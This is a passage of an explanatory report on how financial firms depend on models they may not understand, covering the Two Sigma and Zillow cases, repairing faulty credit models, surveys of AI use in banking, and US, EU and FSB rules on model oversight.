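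Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu altered the models after the firm approved them, and that Wu received about $23 million in pay for one year as a result. When the firm uncovered the scheme, Wu allegedly changed the models again to hide the earlier changes. Neither the SEC nor the prosecutors explain how the firm found out. Wu was a fugitive when the charges were announced in September 2025, and no court had ruled on them.

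Wu has denied responsibility for the losses and blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). In a court filing, Wu said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC had separately criticised Two Sigma's controls earlier in 2025. Staff had warned that many employees could freely alter a database holding some of the models' settings, and the firm took four years to address the problem.

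The official accounts describe models that forecast prices from data, but don't say whether the models used machine learning. If the allegations are true, the main causes were concealment and weak controls. The firm could have caught the changes without understanding why a model made a given forecast, by comparing each model's current settings with the approved ones every night, or by measuring how closely the forecasts of supposedly different models moved together.

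### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, used machine learning in the business of buying and reselling houses that it started in 2018. In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the next quarter.

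Zillow blamed the failure on the difficulty of forecasting house prices. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, it said the pandemic and the boom that followed had made its forecasts sometimes too high and sometimes too low. By this account, the failure was a case of distribution shift.

Investors suing the company give a different account. A federal judge summarised their allegations in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order that allowed most of the case to continue. At that stage, the court had to assume the allegations were true.

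According to the investors, Zillow's models at first underestimated how fast prices were rising, so its offers were too low and it missed its targets for buying houses. Managers responded with "Project Ketchup", which added an average of 4% to 8% to offers between about June and August 2021. Purchases rose from an average of 1,823 a quarter to 7,359. Zillow also cut what it paid for renovations, contractors began refusing work, and unsold houses piled up.

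Figures in the order suggest why the increase could have seemed reasonable. Zillow aimed to come within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each house, but in the second quarter it made about 5.8%. Taking 4 to 8 points off that would leave between a 1.8% profit and a 2.2% loss, almost exactly the target range. But that assumes prices keep rising as fast as before. If they rose 5 points less while Zillow held the houses, it would lose roughly 3% to 7% on each one.

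The order records an allegation that in February 2021 Zillow began making some initial offers without having a pricing expert adjust the model's estimate, as it had done before. Under Project Ketchup, the company then allegedly raised offers above what both the algorithm and the pricing analysts recommended. If that is true, Zillow still had people with relevant expertise, but managers overruled them along with the model. The order contains no allegation that Zillow forbade its staff to correct prices.

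Zillow disputes the investors' account and has argued that the increases were no different from other adjustments to its pricing models. In July 2026 a judge scheduled the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. Homeowners who sold to Zillow at inflated prices benefited, so the shareholders are the ones seeking compensation. Mealey's *Investors, Online Home-Selling Company Reach $39M Settlement In Stock-Drop Suit* (2026) reports that a judge approved a $39 million settlement in a similar case, in which investors accused another online home-selling company of making false statements about its AI pricing algorithm.

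Both explanations of Zillow's losses could be partly right, since the model could have misjudged the market and managers could have made the mistake more expensive. Neither explanation depends on the model being opaque. If the investors are right, the losses happened mainly because people who wanted to meet a target overrode the model on thousands of houses at once.

### Noticing a fault and acting on it

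In each case, someone had useful information before the end. AXA Rosenberg's employee wanted to fix the error at once and, according to the SEC's *AXA Rosenberg*, a senior executive there argued for telling the chief executive. Two Sigma's staff had reported the open database, and Knight's staff had the emails. At Zillow, former employees say managers discussed the price increases openly at company meetings. Experienced staff are therefore of limited use unless they can stop a system or report a problem to someone who has no reason to hide it.

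However, these cases don't show that expertise is unimportant. A loss is more likely to become a legal case if there is evidence that somebody knew about the problem, so investigated failures will overrepresent cases of this kind. If a bank's last experienced underwriter retired and a fault then went unnoticed, there would be no ignored warning to investigate.

None of the four firms decided loan applications, and lenders' faults may be harder to see from outside. AXA Rosenberg's clients could look through their holdings and notice too many shares from one industry. A refused borrower sees only one decision and can't tell whether the lender has wrongly refused many similar applicants. Borrowers who wrongly get a loan are unlikely to complain at first.

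### Repairing a learned model

Once the AXA Rosenberg employee had found the missing conversion, the fix was clear because everyone knew what the optimizer should have done. A programmer could add the conversion and check that the optimizer worked as intended. A learned model comes with no separate description of the right answer for each applicant to check it against. Its developers want accurate estimates, but the rule for producing them comes from the data.

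In the earlier example, a lender's system sometimes records a business's turnover as its owner's income. If the mistake began after the lender trained the model, correcting the incomes is enough. If the training data contained it too, correcting new applications can create a different fault. Suppose half of the self-employed people with a recorded income of $300,000 in the training data really earned that much, and 2% of them defaulted. For the other half, the figure was their business's turnover, and 10% of them defaulted. The model therefore estimates a 6% risk of default for self-employed people with a recorded income of $300,000. After the correction, only those who really earn $300,000 have that recorded income, but the model still estimates their risk at 6% instead of 2%. With a cut-off of 5%, the lender refuses all of them.

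The lender therefore has to retrain the model on corrected data, which can change decisions about people the fault never affected. The tests of equally accurate models showed that even a new random seed can change decisions. Suppose the lender receives 100,000 applications a year, the fault affects 300 of them, and retraining reverses 2% of the other decisions. The lender would change nearly 2,000 other decisions to repair those 300. Some of the changes will be improvements, but the lender won't know which ones for some time.

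A lender can catch some unexpected changes in a new model's decisions by scoring last year's applications with both the old and new models and having underwriters read a sample of the files where the decisions differ. If most of the new refusals are nurses on temporary contracts, for example, the lender should find out why before using the new model. The lender needs credit expertise to judge the files and model expertise to trace the cause.

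Another option is to leave the model unchanged and add a rule, such as sending every self-employed applicant with an income above $200,000 to an underwriter. A rule is quick to add and doesn't affect other applicants. But rules accumulate, and someone has to remember why each one is there. Knight's old code, for example, did no harm until the firm reused the switch that activated it.

Retraining takes even longer when conditions have changed, because the lender must wait for repayment records from the new conditions. In the meantime, it can raise the score needed for approval, lend less to the affected group or rely more on human judgement. Each option requires someone to judge which borrowers have become riskier.

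### When a supplier holds the model

A lender whose supplier keeps the model's logic secret, as Main Finance's did, can't do most of this itself.

AXA Rosenberg had a similar division within one group. The research company owned the code, and the companies that managed clients' money used only the model to make investment decisions. The London team reported to the group's chief investment officer, but had to test the model without knowing what the research staff already knew. The team was close to identifying the error by August 2009, and some of the research staff admitted it in September. An outside supplier could have even more reason to stay silent, because it might lose customers by admitting a fault.

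A contract can require the supplier to report errors, keep old versions of the model and let the lender run tests, but the lender still needs people who can design the tests and understand the results. If several lenders use the same model, they may disagree about how to repair it, because a change that helps a car lender could hurt one that makes small personal loans.

### Working out who was harmed

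To compensate people harmed before the model was repaired, the lender has to reconstruct its old decisions. It needs the model version, applicant details and cut-off from the time of each decision. AXA Rosenberg's settlement required a consultant to review how the firm documented errors and kept earlier versions of its code.

When a lender corrects a learned model, equally accurate corrected versions can disagree about who was wrongly refused. The lender could retrain the model 20 times and compensate every refused applicant whom most of the versions would have approved. That would be fairer than relying on a single version, but the lender would still have to decide what to do about applicants whom nine of the 20 would have approved.

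The harm is also harder to calculate than an investment loss. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses someone a three-year loan of $10,000 at 10% interest, and the person borrows elsewhere at 18%. The extra interest comes to about $1,400. If the person couldn't borrow at all and lost a job because they had no car, no model can calculate the loss, and somebody has to contact the applicant to find out what happened.

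### Deciding by hand in the meantime

A lender that withdraws a faulty model has to decide applications another way while it repairs the model. If it receives 5,000 applications a month and an underwriter needs half an hour for each, the work takes 2,500 hours. That would require about 19 underwriters, each with 130 hours a month for reading files. A lender with three underwriters could handle 780 applications, fewer than one in six. The car lenders that Khoei studied may have faced a similar shortage during the pandemic.

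The lender can reduce the number of underwriters it needs. It could keep an old scorecard ready to use, send only the affected applicants to underwriters, or pause one type of loan. The scorecard needs regular checks against recent repayments because it can go out of date while unused. Switching to it won't help if it shares the model's fault, for example because both take incomes from the same faulty system.

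Sometimes stopping is the right fallback. Knight needed a way to disconnect its router much more than it needed people who could send millions of orders by hand. Zillow wound down its house-buying business over several quarters. A lender that stops loses some business, but applicants may be hurt more if they have nowhere else to borrow, as small businesses found when online lenders withdrew in March 2020.

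### Whether AI agents could find the fault

If model experts are scarce, a firm might use AI agents to diagnose faults. These are language models that can run programs, read the results and choose what to try next. An agent could have given AXA Rosenberg's optimizer two portfolios that differed only in how much they held in one industry, and found that the optimizer rated them as equally risky. At Knight, an agent could have read all 97 emails and compared the code on the eight servers. Agents can run many more such tests than a person can.

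But once someone has thought of these checks, ordinary software can also run them. The agent would be most useful for thinking of checks that nobody at the firm had considered. For a learned credit model, for instance, it could lower the debt in thousands of customer records to see whose score gets worse. It could also read the loan files and question a hairdresser's income of $300,000. This would replace some of the credit and modelling expertise that a lender has lost.

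Agents can't observe repayments that haven't happened yet, so an agent with only a lender's loan data would have the same blind spot as the monitors Solozobov tested. An agent that could also read the news might do better. It could reason that government relief had made credit scores misleading, as Khoei thinks underwriters did in the pandemic. But the lender couldn't check the agent's judgement about borrowers for months.

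*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes another risk, false confidence. If an agent builds a credit model and a copy of that agent checks it, both may overlook that the data lack outcomes for refused applicants. A different agent, or a person with lending experience, is more likely to make different mistakes.

False alarms also take work. Suppose an agent examines 200 groups of borrowers, and the model is faulty for one of them. The agent has a 90% chance of finding the fault, but wrongly raises an alarm about 5% of the healthy groups. The lender should expect about ten false alarms and, usually, one real one. The agent can rule out some of these alarms with further tests. For the rest, someone has to decide whether to withdraw the model, retrain it or do nothing, and that person may be no better at judging the agent's explanation than at judging the model's.

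A better diagnosis would not have helped much where people concealed the fault. If an agent had found AXA Rosenberg's error and reported it only to Barr Rosenberg, he could have told it to keep quiet too. To prevent this, a firm would have to send the agent's findings to someone outside the team that built the model, and keep a record that the team couldn't delete.

A lender could measure how well agents find and repair faults by planting some in copies of its models. These could include coding errors like AXA Rosenberg's, wrong incomes in the training data, and changes in how certain borrowers repay. Agents, modellers and underwriters would each get the same files and number of days, without knowing which copies were faulty. The lender would count the faults each group found, the false alarms it raised, and how many other decisions its proposed repairs would change.

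## Surveys of how banks use models and how well they understand them

Surveys give a rough idea of how many firms depend on models they don't fully understand, which four investigated failures can't show. But firms choose whether to answer the surveys, and their answers are self-reported.

### Who answered

Most of the recent figures come from three surveys. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series that the Bank runs with another UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) covers 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, 105 of which answered every part. Berchem, in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (July 2026), encouraged all firms to respond before the survey closed at the end of that month. Firms with more to report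 about AI may have been more likely to respond.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on responses from 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to them, and 130 central banks and other authorities, collected between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the financial firms, more than half were fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and 37% had 50 employees or fewer. The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office supported the work.

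*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by the research firm FT Longitude and two technology companies, SAS and Microsoft. Both companies sell AI systems to banks, and SAS also sells risk-management software. The survey's main findings are that banks expect autonomous decisions but lack the controls for them, and SAS and Microsoft could gain if bankers believed this. The UK survey may instead overstate firms' controls, because the firms were describing them to their own regulators.

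The choice of firms can matter more than the wording of the questions. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21% of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI. The regulators had found 75% a few months earlier. Both figures could be right if the regulators heard mainly from large firms. Suppose that a tenth of all firms are large and 75% of those use AI, while only 15% of small firms do:

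0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 15% = 21%

For a typical borrower, the higher figure may be the better guide, since a large bank handles far more applications than a small broker.

### How common AI is in lending

In the 2026 UK survey, 86% of firms were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. According to DIGIT, the regulators warned against comparing the years too directly, because the firms and the scope of the survey had changed. In the euro area, over 85% of significant banks use AI, according to European Central Bank (ECB) data cited in KPMG's *Innovation drive*.

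Fewer figures cover lending itself. In the Cambridge survey, 54% of financial firms were at least piloting AI to model credit risk. That sample includes insurers and payment companies, so the share among lenders may be higher. The European Banking Authority's *Special topic* lists credit scoring and creditworthiness checks among the areas in which most EU banks use AI. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong increase in AI uses at European banks between 2023 and 2024, including credit scoring. In the FT Longitude survey, 299 of the 300 banks used some form of AI in credit and risk decisions.

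These figures don't show how many lenders use opaque models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which covered 118 firms, gradient boosting was the most common type of model, accounting for 32% of AI uses. But firms also included linear models among their AI uses, and people can often interpret those. Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as AI, as staff did at the German lenders that Züger and colleagues studied.

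Much of the recent growth has little to do with lending. By 2026, generative AI, which produces text, computer code and other content, made up 56% of the systems UK firms reported. About 31% of all systems were in operations and IT, and no other business area had more than 11%.

### How much the systems decide alone

The 2024 UK survey found some automated decision-making in 55% of AI uses. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning a person was supposed to oversee critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of all AI uses were fully autonomous.

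The 2026 survey included questions about AI agents. The table shows shares of the 105 firms that answered in full. Many of these firms used agents in more than one way.

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Take actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act with some independence, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

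The last row represents about two firms. At most 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

The 2% in 2024 was a share of AI uses, while the 2% in 2026 was a share of firms, so comparing them doesn't show whether anything changed. Neither figure measures the share of decisions. Suppose a bank has 50 AI systems. Of these, 49 help staff write emails and search documents, and one decides 200,000 loan applications a year without a person. Only 2% of the bank's systems are autonomous, but that one system makes all of those loan decisions. Main Finance, where loan consultants can't override the system, could similarly report a small share of autonomous systems in a survey.

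Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems in the 2026 survey. The share of systems that firms rated as highly important to their business or customers fell from 16% to 7% in two years. The number of such systems rose, but the number of less important ones grew faster.

FT Longitude's respondents expected much more autonomy, with 76% of the 300 banks expecting AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031. The UK figures cover agents and only the next year, so the two results are compatible. Respondents may also have had different kinds of automation in mind. Some lenders have approved car loans automatically for years, so one respondent could have been thinking of a credit-card scorecard and another of an agent that reads a company's accounts and sets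 its loan terms. The 76% is best read as a sign of what banks intend.

Large investment firms, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, still don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. "AI" here presumably refers to the newer AI agents, because investment firms have long used programs that automatically turn forecasts into orders.

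### How well firms understand their systems

In 2024, 46% of UK firms using or planning to use AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to the use of models from outside suppliers.

In the 2026 survey, according to Wraight, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems their firms had built, but only 24% reported it for systems from suppliers. For these, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts instead. Suppliers' share of the most important systems had also grown, from 35% to 53%.

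Some of this opacity is due to secrecy. When asked what held back their use of suppliers' AI, 34% of firms named limited transparency. The most common difficulty in governing AI, chosen by 54%, was applying the usual model-risk checks to suppliers' models.

Deep knowledge of an in-house system may also be limited to very few people. A bank could truthfully report deep knowledge of its credit model if three developers understood it and none of its 200 underwriters did, and it would give the same answer if two of those developers left. AccComp lost most of its remaining expertise when one accountant left.

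In the 2024 UK survey, 81% of firms using AI had some method of explaining their models, and 64% used SHAP or a closely related method. In the Cambridge survey, half of the financial firms used such methods, and the rest either didn't or were unsure. The difference may be partly because the Cambridge sample included many small companies. Of the companies that sell AI to financial firms, 52% rated their clients' expertise with these methods as low or non-existent. Suppliers that also sell advice have an interest in rating their clients' expertise as low, but the tests on credit-card applicants showed that a lender could easily choose an unsuitable method.

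In the FT Longitude survey, 63% of bankers said they would use a black-box model that gave better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. The question is hypothetical, and a banker who would give up explanations for a large gain in profit might not do so for a small one.

The case for opaque models assumes that firms monitor a model's results to make up for not understanding how it works. In the 2026 UK survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had company-wide AI policies or standards, but DIGIT reports that only around half had ongoing monitoring and around half reviewed their systems periodically. About two-thirds of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey weren't monitoring their AI for bias.

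The controls that FT Longitude asked about matter more in some businesses than in others. Only 19% of the banks monitored in real time for drift (changes in the data or in a model's accuracy), but a lender loses little by checking weekly, since it waits a year or more to learn whether borrowers repay. The 42% with no defined way to switch off a malfunctioning model have a more serious gap, especially if they trade, as Knight Capital did.

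The ECB has looked at controls more closely, but at fewer banks. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* summarises the ECB's 2025 workshops with 13 banks on credit scoring and fraud detection. About half the banks had introduced policies or committees specifically for AI. The ECB describes the workshops as exploratory, so they don't amount to an inspection of the banks' models.

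### Jobs and skills

The Cambridge survey included a risk similar to skill erosion, "loss of human oversight and collective forgetting". The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance explains that teams may lose institutional memory and the ability to run a process by hand in a crisis. Of the financial firms, 55% chose this as a leading risk, compared with 42% of the authorities. Traditional institutions chose it most often, at 60%. Only 37% of the firms chose the opacity of models.

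These answers measure how worried banks are, and they combine two separate fears. A bank may fear that a fast system will act before anyone can stop it, even if its underwriters are excellent, or that nobody remembers how to do the underwriting, even if its system is slow.

In the same survey, 13% of the financial firms had seen job losses from AI over the previous three years, and an equal share had seen gains. By 2030, 24% expected a net reduction in jobs, 10% expected a net increase, and about 25% expected people to retrain without large losses. Respondents were more optimistic about their own organisations, where 36% expected a net increase. Some of that may be wishful thinking, but growing fintechs could also add staff while older banks cut them. Respondents most often expected net increases (44%) in commercial and wholesale banking, which includes lending to businesses.

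These figures are respondents' reports and expectations, not headcounts, and they cover all jobs, not just loan officers, underwriters and the people who validate models. Announced job cuts are also weak evidence. A bank that announces 2,000 cuts may take years to make them, achieve them by not replacing people who leave, or hire elsewhere at the same time. Only payroll figures from before and after, broken down by role, would show how many underwriters had gone.

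Even those figures wouldn't measure skill. Suppose a bank has 100 lending staff, all of whom have decided loans themselves, and it then automates the decisions. Each year a tenth of the staff leave, and the bank replaces them with people who have never judged an application. After seven years, the number who ever did so is:

100 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 48

The bank still employs 100 people, but more than half of its experienced lenders are gone, and the rest are out of practice. Another bank could cut 30 data-entry jobs without losing any credit expertise.

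There is little evidence on training. *Banking has an AI blind spot* (Thomas, 2026) argues that banks racing to adopt AI often neglect basic banking education for new employees, executives and directors. It is an opinion article, and testing its claim would require figures on courses and supervised lending decisions.

Some banks still rely on human judgement for important decisions about credit. According to accounting advisers in *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, July 2026), banks were using AI to update borrowers' credit scores and property values, but generally not to decide how much money to set aside for bad loans. A bank has to explain that amount to auditors and regulators, which is difficult if an opaque model produced it. One adviser, Gabe Nachand, had not seen a bank correct its accounts because of bad data in an AI model for loan losses.

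The advisers described what they saw among banks but did not count the banks. Setting aside money for losses also differs from approving a loan. It keeps some staff in practice at judging how a recession or a fall in property prices might affect a whole group of borrowers, which is useful when conditions change, but gives them less practice at spotting errors in a single applicant's file.

People who check models also still have some power. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers meetings the Bank of England held with firms in late 2025, reports that cautious risk staff and traditional validation methods were slowing the introduction of AI. These delays aren't proof of expertise, though, since a validator may delay a model because they have found a fault or because they don't understand it.

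Banks may gain less than they expect from cutting these checks. In ProSight's *Banking Industry Executive Perspectives on the Future of Human+AI*, Til Schuermann of the consultancy Oliver Wyman says banks have already moved some model-risk work abroad or to cheaper staff, so automating it would save less. Moving the work doesn't necessarily reduce a bank's model expertise, but it may further separate the people who know the model from those who know the borrowers.

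The main findings of the Cambridge, UK and FT Longitude surveys do not include how many staff can still judge a loan without the model, which is the figure that matters most here. A survey could get closer by asking each lender how many employees had decided at least 50 applications in the past year without seeing a score, and how many applications they could handle in a month if the model were unavailable. The answers would show how much practice and capacity the lender had, but it would have to test its staff on old files to measure their judgement.

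## What supervisors and courts require, and what they can check

Surveys depend on what firms choose to report, whereas a supervisor can demand a bank's records and question its staff, and a court can order a lender to reveal how it reached a decision. Either could find out whether anyone at a lender can still judge a loan or understands the lender's model. But the rules rarely require a direct check of this, and supervisors and courts need expertise to recognise a bad answer.

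### What replaced the 2011 US guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7 in April 2011. It was the main US text on managing models until April 2026, when the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

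Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. An examiner who finds that nobody has independently checked a credit model therefore has to show why the omission is dangerous, which takes more expertise than noting that a document is missing. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 guidance had no such threshold, according to a comparison by the consultancy Management Solutions (2026).

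The guidance covers statistical models and ordinary machine learning, including boosted trees. It leaves out systems that only follow fixed rules, as well as generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". If a lender replaced its boosted trees with a language model that reads the whole application file, the guidance would no longer cover its loan decisions, even though a language model's stated reasons are harder to check. The agencies still expect the bank to choose suitable controls, and in April they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

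### One model's path through the checks

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets builds a boosted-tree model for car loans. It first enters the model in its inventory, a list of the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail about each to understand its risks. Under the guidance, banks should also consider risks that several models share, such as a common source of data. If the bank's backup scorecard takes incomes from the same faulty system as the main model, the bank can discover this from the inventory, but only if whoever wrote the entries knew where the incomes came from.

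Validation comes next, usually before the bank first uses the model. Validators examine the design, the data and the developers' assumptions, and compare the model's predictions with what happened to past borrowers. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance allows validators to use substitutes, such as measures of interpretability or a comparison with another model. These substitutes are practical for boosted trees, but someone has to choose a suitable explanation tool and a comparison model with different weaknesses.

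Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether it still performs as expected when customers or the economy change. If it performs poorly, the bank may adjust it, rebuild it or add a correction to its output. Until the bank knows which borrowers repay, it has to interpret early arrears and changes in the applications.

At every stage, the guidance calls for "effective challenge", in which objective experts question the model and can get it changed. The Federal Reserve's letter accompanying the 2011 version said this depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". The 2026 version calls for expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The AXA Rosenberg employee who found the missing conversion was competent but lacked the influence to get the model changed.

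The 2026 guidance notes that business managers who use a model may also question its assumptions when its results surprise them. A car-loan manager who knows the borrowers might ask why the model suddenly favours self-employed people, while one who has never judged a loan may not find this surprising. This is one of the few places where the guidance relies on something like credit expertise. It describes such questions as useful but does not ask banks to make sure that anyone can still raise them.

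Someone must also be accountable for the result. The guidance calls for clear roles and attention to conflicts of interest, for instance between developers and validators, but does not mention a bank's board of directors.

A bank that buys its model from a supplier may never see the code. Under the guidance, supervisors still expect the bank to understand the model's design, data and performance, and to track its results. Outside parties can do the validation, so a bank could satisfy much of the guidance by hiring consultants for a few weeks, but it would lose their model expertise when they left.

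### The OCC's framework for AI, and its critics

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, including for credit decisions. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, including existing systems, whether or not they outperform people. It mainly covers generative AI and agents, which the April guidance had left out. It sets no requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

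The framework ties the strength of controls to what could go wrong, not to how advanced the system is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same logic, a plain scorecard that decides 200,000 loans a year deserves more scrutiny than a chatbot that summarises meetings.

The OCC's framework also distinguishes two kinds of human control, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human in the loop approves an output before the bank uses it, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Banks may choose between them based on the consequences of a mistake, whether they can reverse it, and how many decisions the system makes.

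Later that month, Better Markets, an advocacy group that wants stricter financial regulation, complained that the framework doesn't address the risk of an AI model refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Evan LeFlore of Better Markets asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain a refusal. A colleague, Phillip Basil, said the framework omitted the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The article draws only on material from Better Markets and includes no reply from the OCC.

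The text partly supports Basil's points. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework mentions boards but only lists things they "may" do, such as setting an appetite for AI risk, meaning how much of it the bank will accept. But the OCC tells examiners that banks don't need a separate AI risk appetite.

The complaint about refusals is harder to assess, because the duty to give reasons comes from other law. According to the framework, AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, though opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. Better Markets (2026) itself argued in August that US law already requires specific and accurate reasons, and that regulators should enforce this however complex the model. On that view, applicants already have a right to such reasons, but examiners lack a way to check that banks respect it. The group also proposes independent audits of lending models, which could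 provide one.

### Whether the stated reasons are true

An examiner can easily confirm that a US lender sent a refusal letter within 30 days and listed no more than four reasons, but has to run the model to find out whether those reasons are true.

Suppose an examiner takes 200 refusal letters from the car lender, and 60 of them give "income too low" as the main reason. The examiner could raise the income in copies of those 60 applications and score them again. If the estimated risk hardly changes in 45 of them, the lender needs to explain why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the examiner forgetting to change debt relative to income, which is a separate input. Judging the explanation requires model expertise at the agency as well as at the lender.

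People with credit expertise can catch a different problem. A refusal letter may accurately report that the model counted a paid-off debt against the applicant. The letter complies with the law, but no sensible lender would want to refuse someone for that reason. The law gives lenders less protection against such mistakes than it gives applicants against false reasons.

### Two European judgments

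The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, generally forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. It allows exceptions, for instance when a contract requires such a decision or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

A lender might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever an outside score suggests. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case where a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the credit bureau Schufa. Schufa gave the applicant the score and explained in general terms how it worked, but kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could be unable to get an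 explanation from either company, because the lender doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score and the bureau says it made no decision.

It is hard to tell whether a lender draws strongly on a score. If loan officers follow it in 990 of 1,000 cases, they may have read every file and found the score sensible, or they may have read none, and counting overrides can't distinguish the two. A supervisor could add 40 files with an obvious problem, such as a salary that stopped two months ago, and count how many the officers catch. To design this test, the supervisor would need to know what an experienced officer should notice.

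The second judgment, in February 2025, concerned the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation has to be intelligible, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that a company might describe how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, which resembles a counterfactual explanation.

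A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' rights. This deals with secrecy, but the judge or official must then understand the model. A judge can read a 16-variable scorecard with some help, but for a model made of hundreds of boosted trees, the judge would probably have to rely on an expert, who would have to rely on explanation tools.

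These rights let one person question one decision. If the same fault caused a thousand refusals, each applicant could receive an accurate and intelligible explanation without anyone noticing the shared cause. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER distinguishes explaining a model from being able to reconstruct a decision, which means recovering the data, the model version, the human actions and the name of the person responsible. A lender can keep these records even if nobody understands the model.

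### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The rule covers loans to individuals, so it excludes most trading models and models that rate companies. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

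The Act requires overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and be able to disregard a result or stop the system. Main Finance's loan consultants couldn't fill this role, because they had no power to override CleverLoan and didn't know its logic. Someone else at the bank might, but the Act doesn't explicitly require this person to be able to judge a loan without the system.

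These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a draft list of 12 practices, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The practices aren't binding, and firms can choose among them. The law firm Skadden still expects the list to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

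The FSB accepts some opacity. A fraud detector may be worth using even if nobody can explain its output, while a system that largely decides who gets credit may need to be more explainable. If a firm can't explain a model well enough, it can limit what the model is used for, test it under extreme conditions, compare it with another model, or have people examine more of its output. If these measures don't reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, it should consider a simpler model, even one that performs worse.

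Similarly, one large bank in the FSB's case studies built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the existing one. In tests, the new model wasn't consistently better and was less stable, and its training data didn't represent the data it would be used on. The bank based its decision to keep the old model on tests of the new model's results, and also on the new model's complexity, which made it harder to assess.

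The FSB advises firms to have staff who didn't design a system monitor it, so that the monitoring is more objective. This makes sense after AXA Rosenberg, where one of the model's programmers hid an error in it. But if only three developers understand a model, following the advice could assign the monitoring to people who don't understand it. The firm would first have to train the independent monitors.

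Industry groups mostly want the FSB's practices to stay flexible. In its reply, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB not to let its practices and case studies turn into prescriptive rules. A small lender with a simple scorecard doesn't need the same controls as an international bank, and a detailed rule about today's models may soon be out of date.

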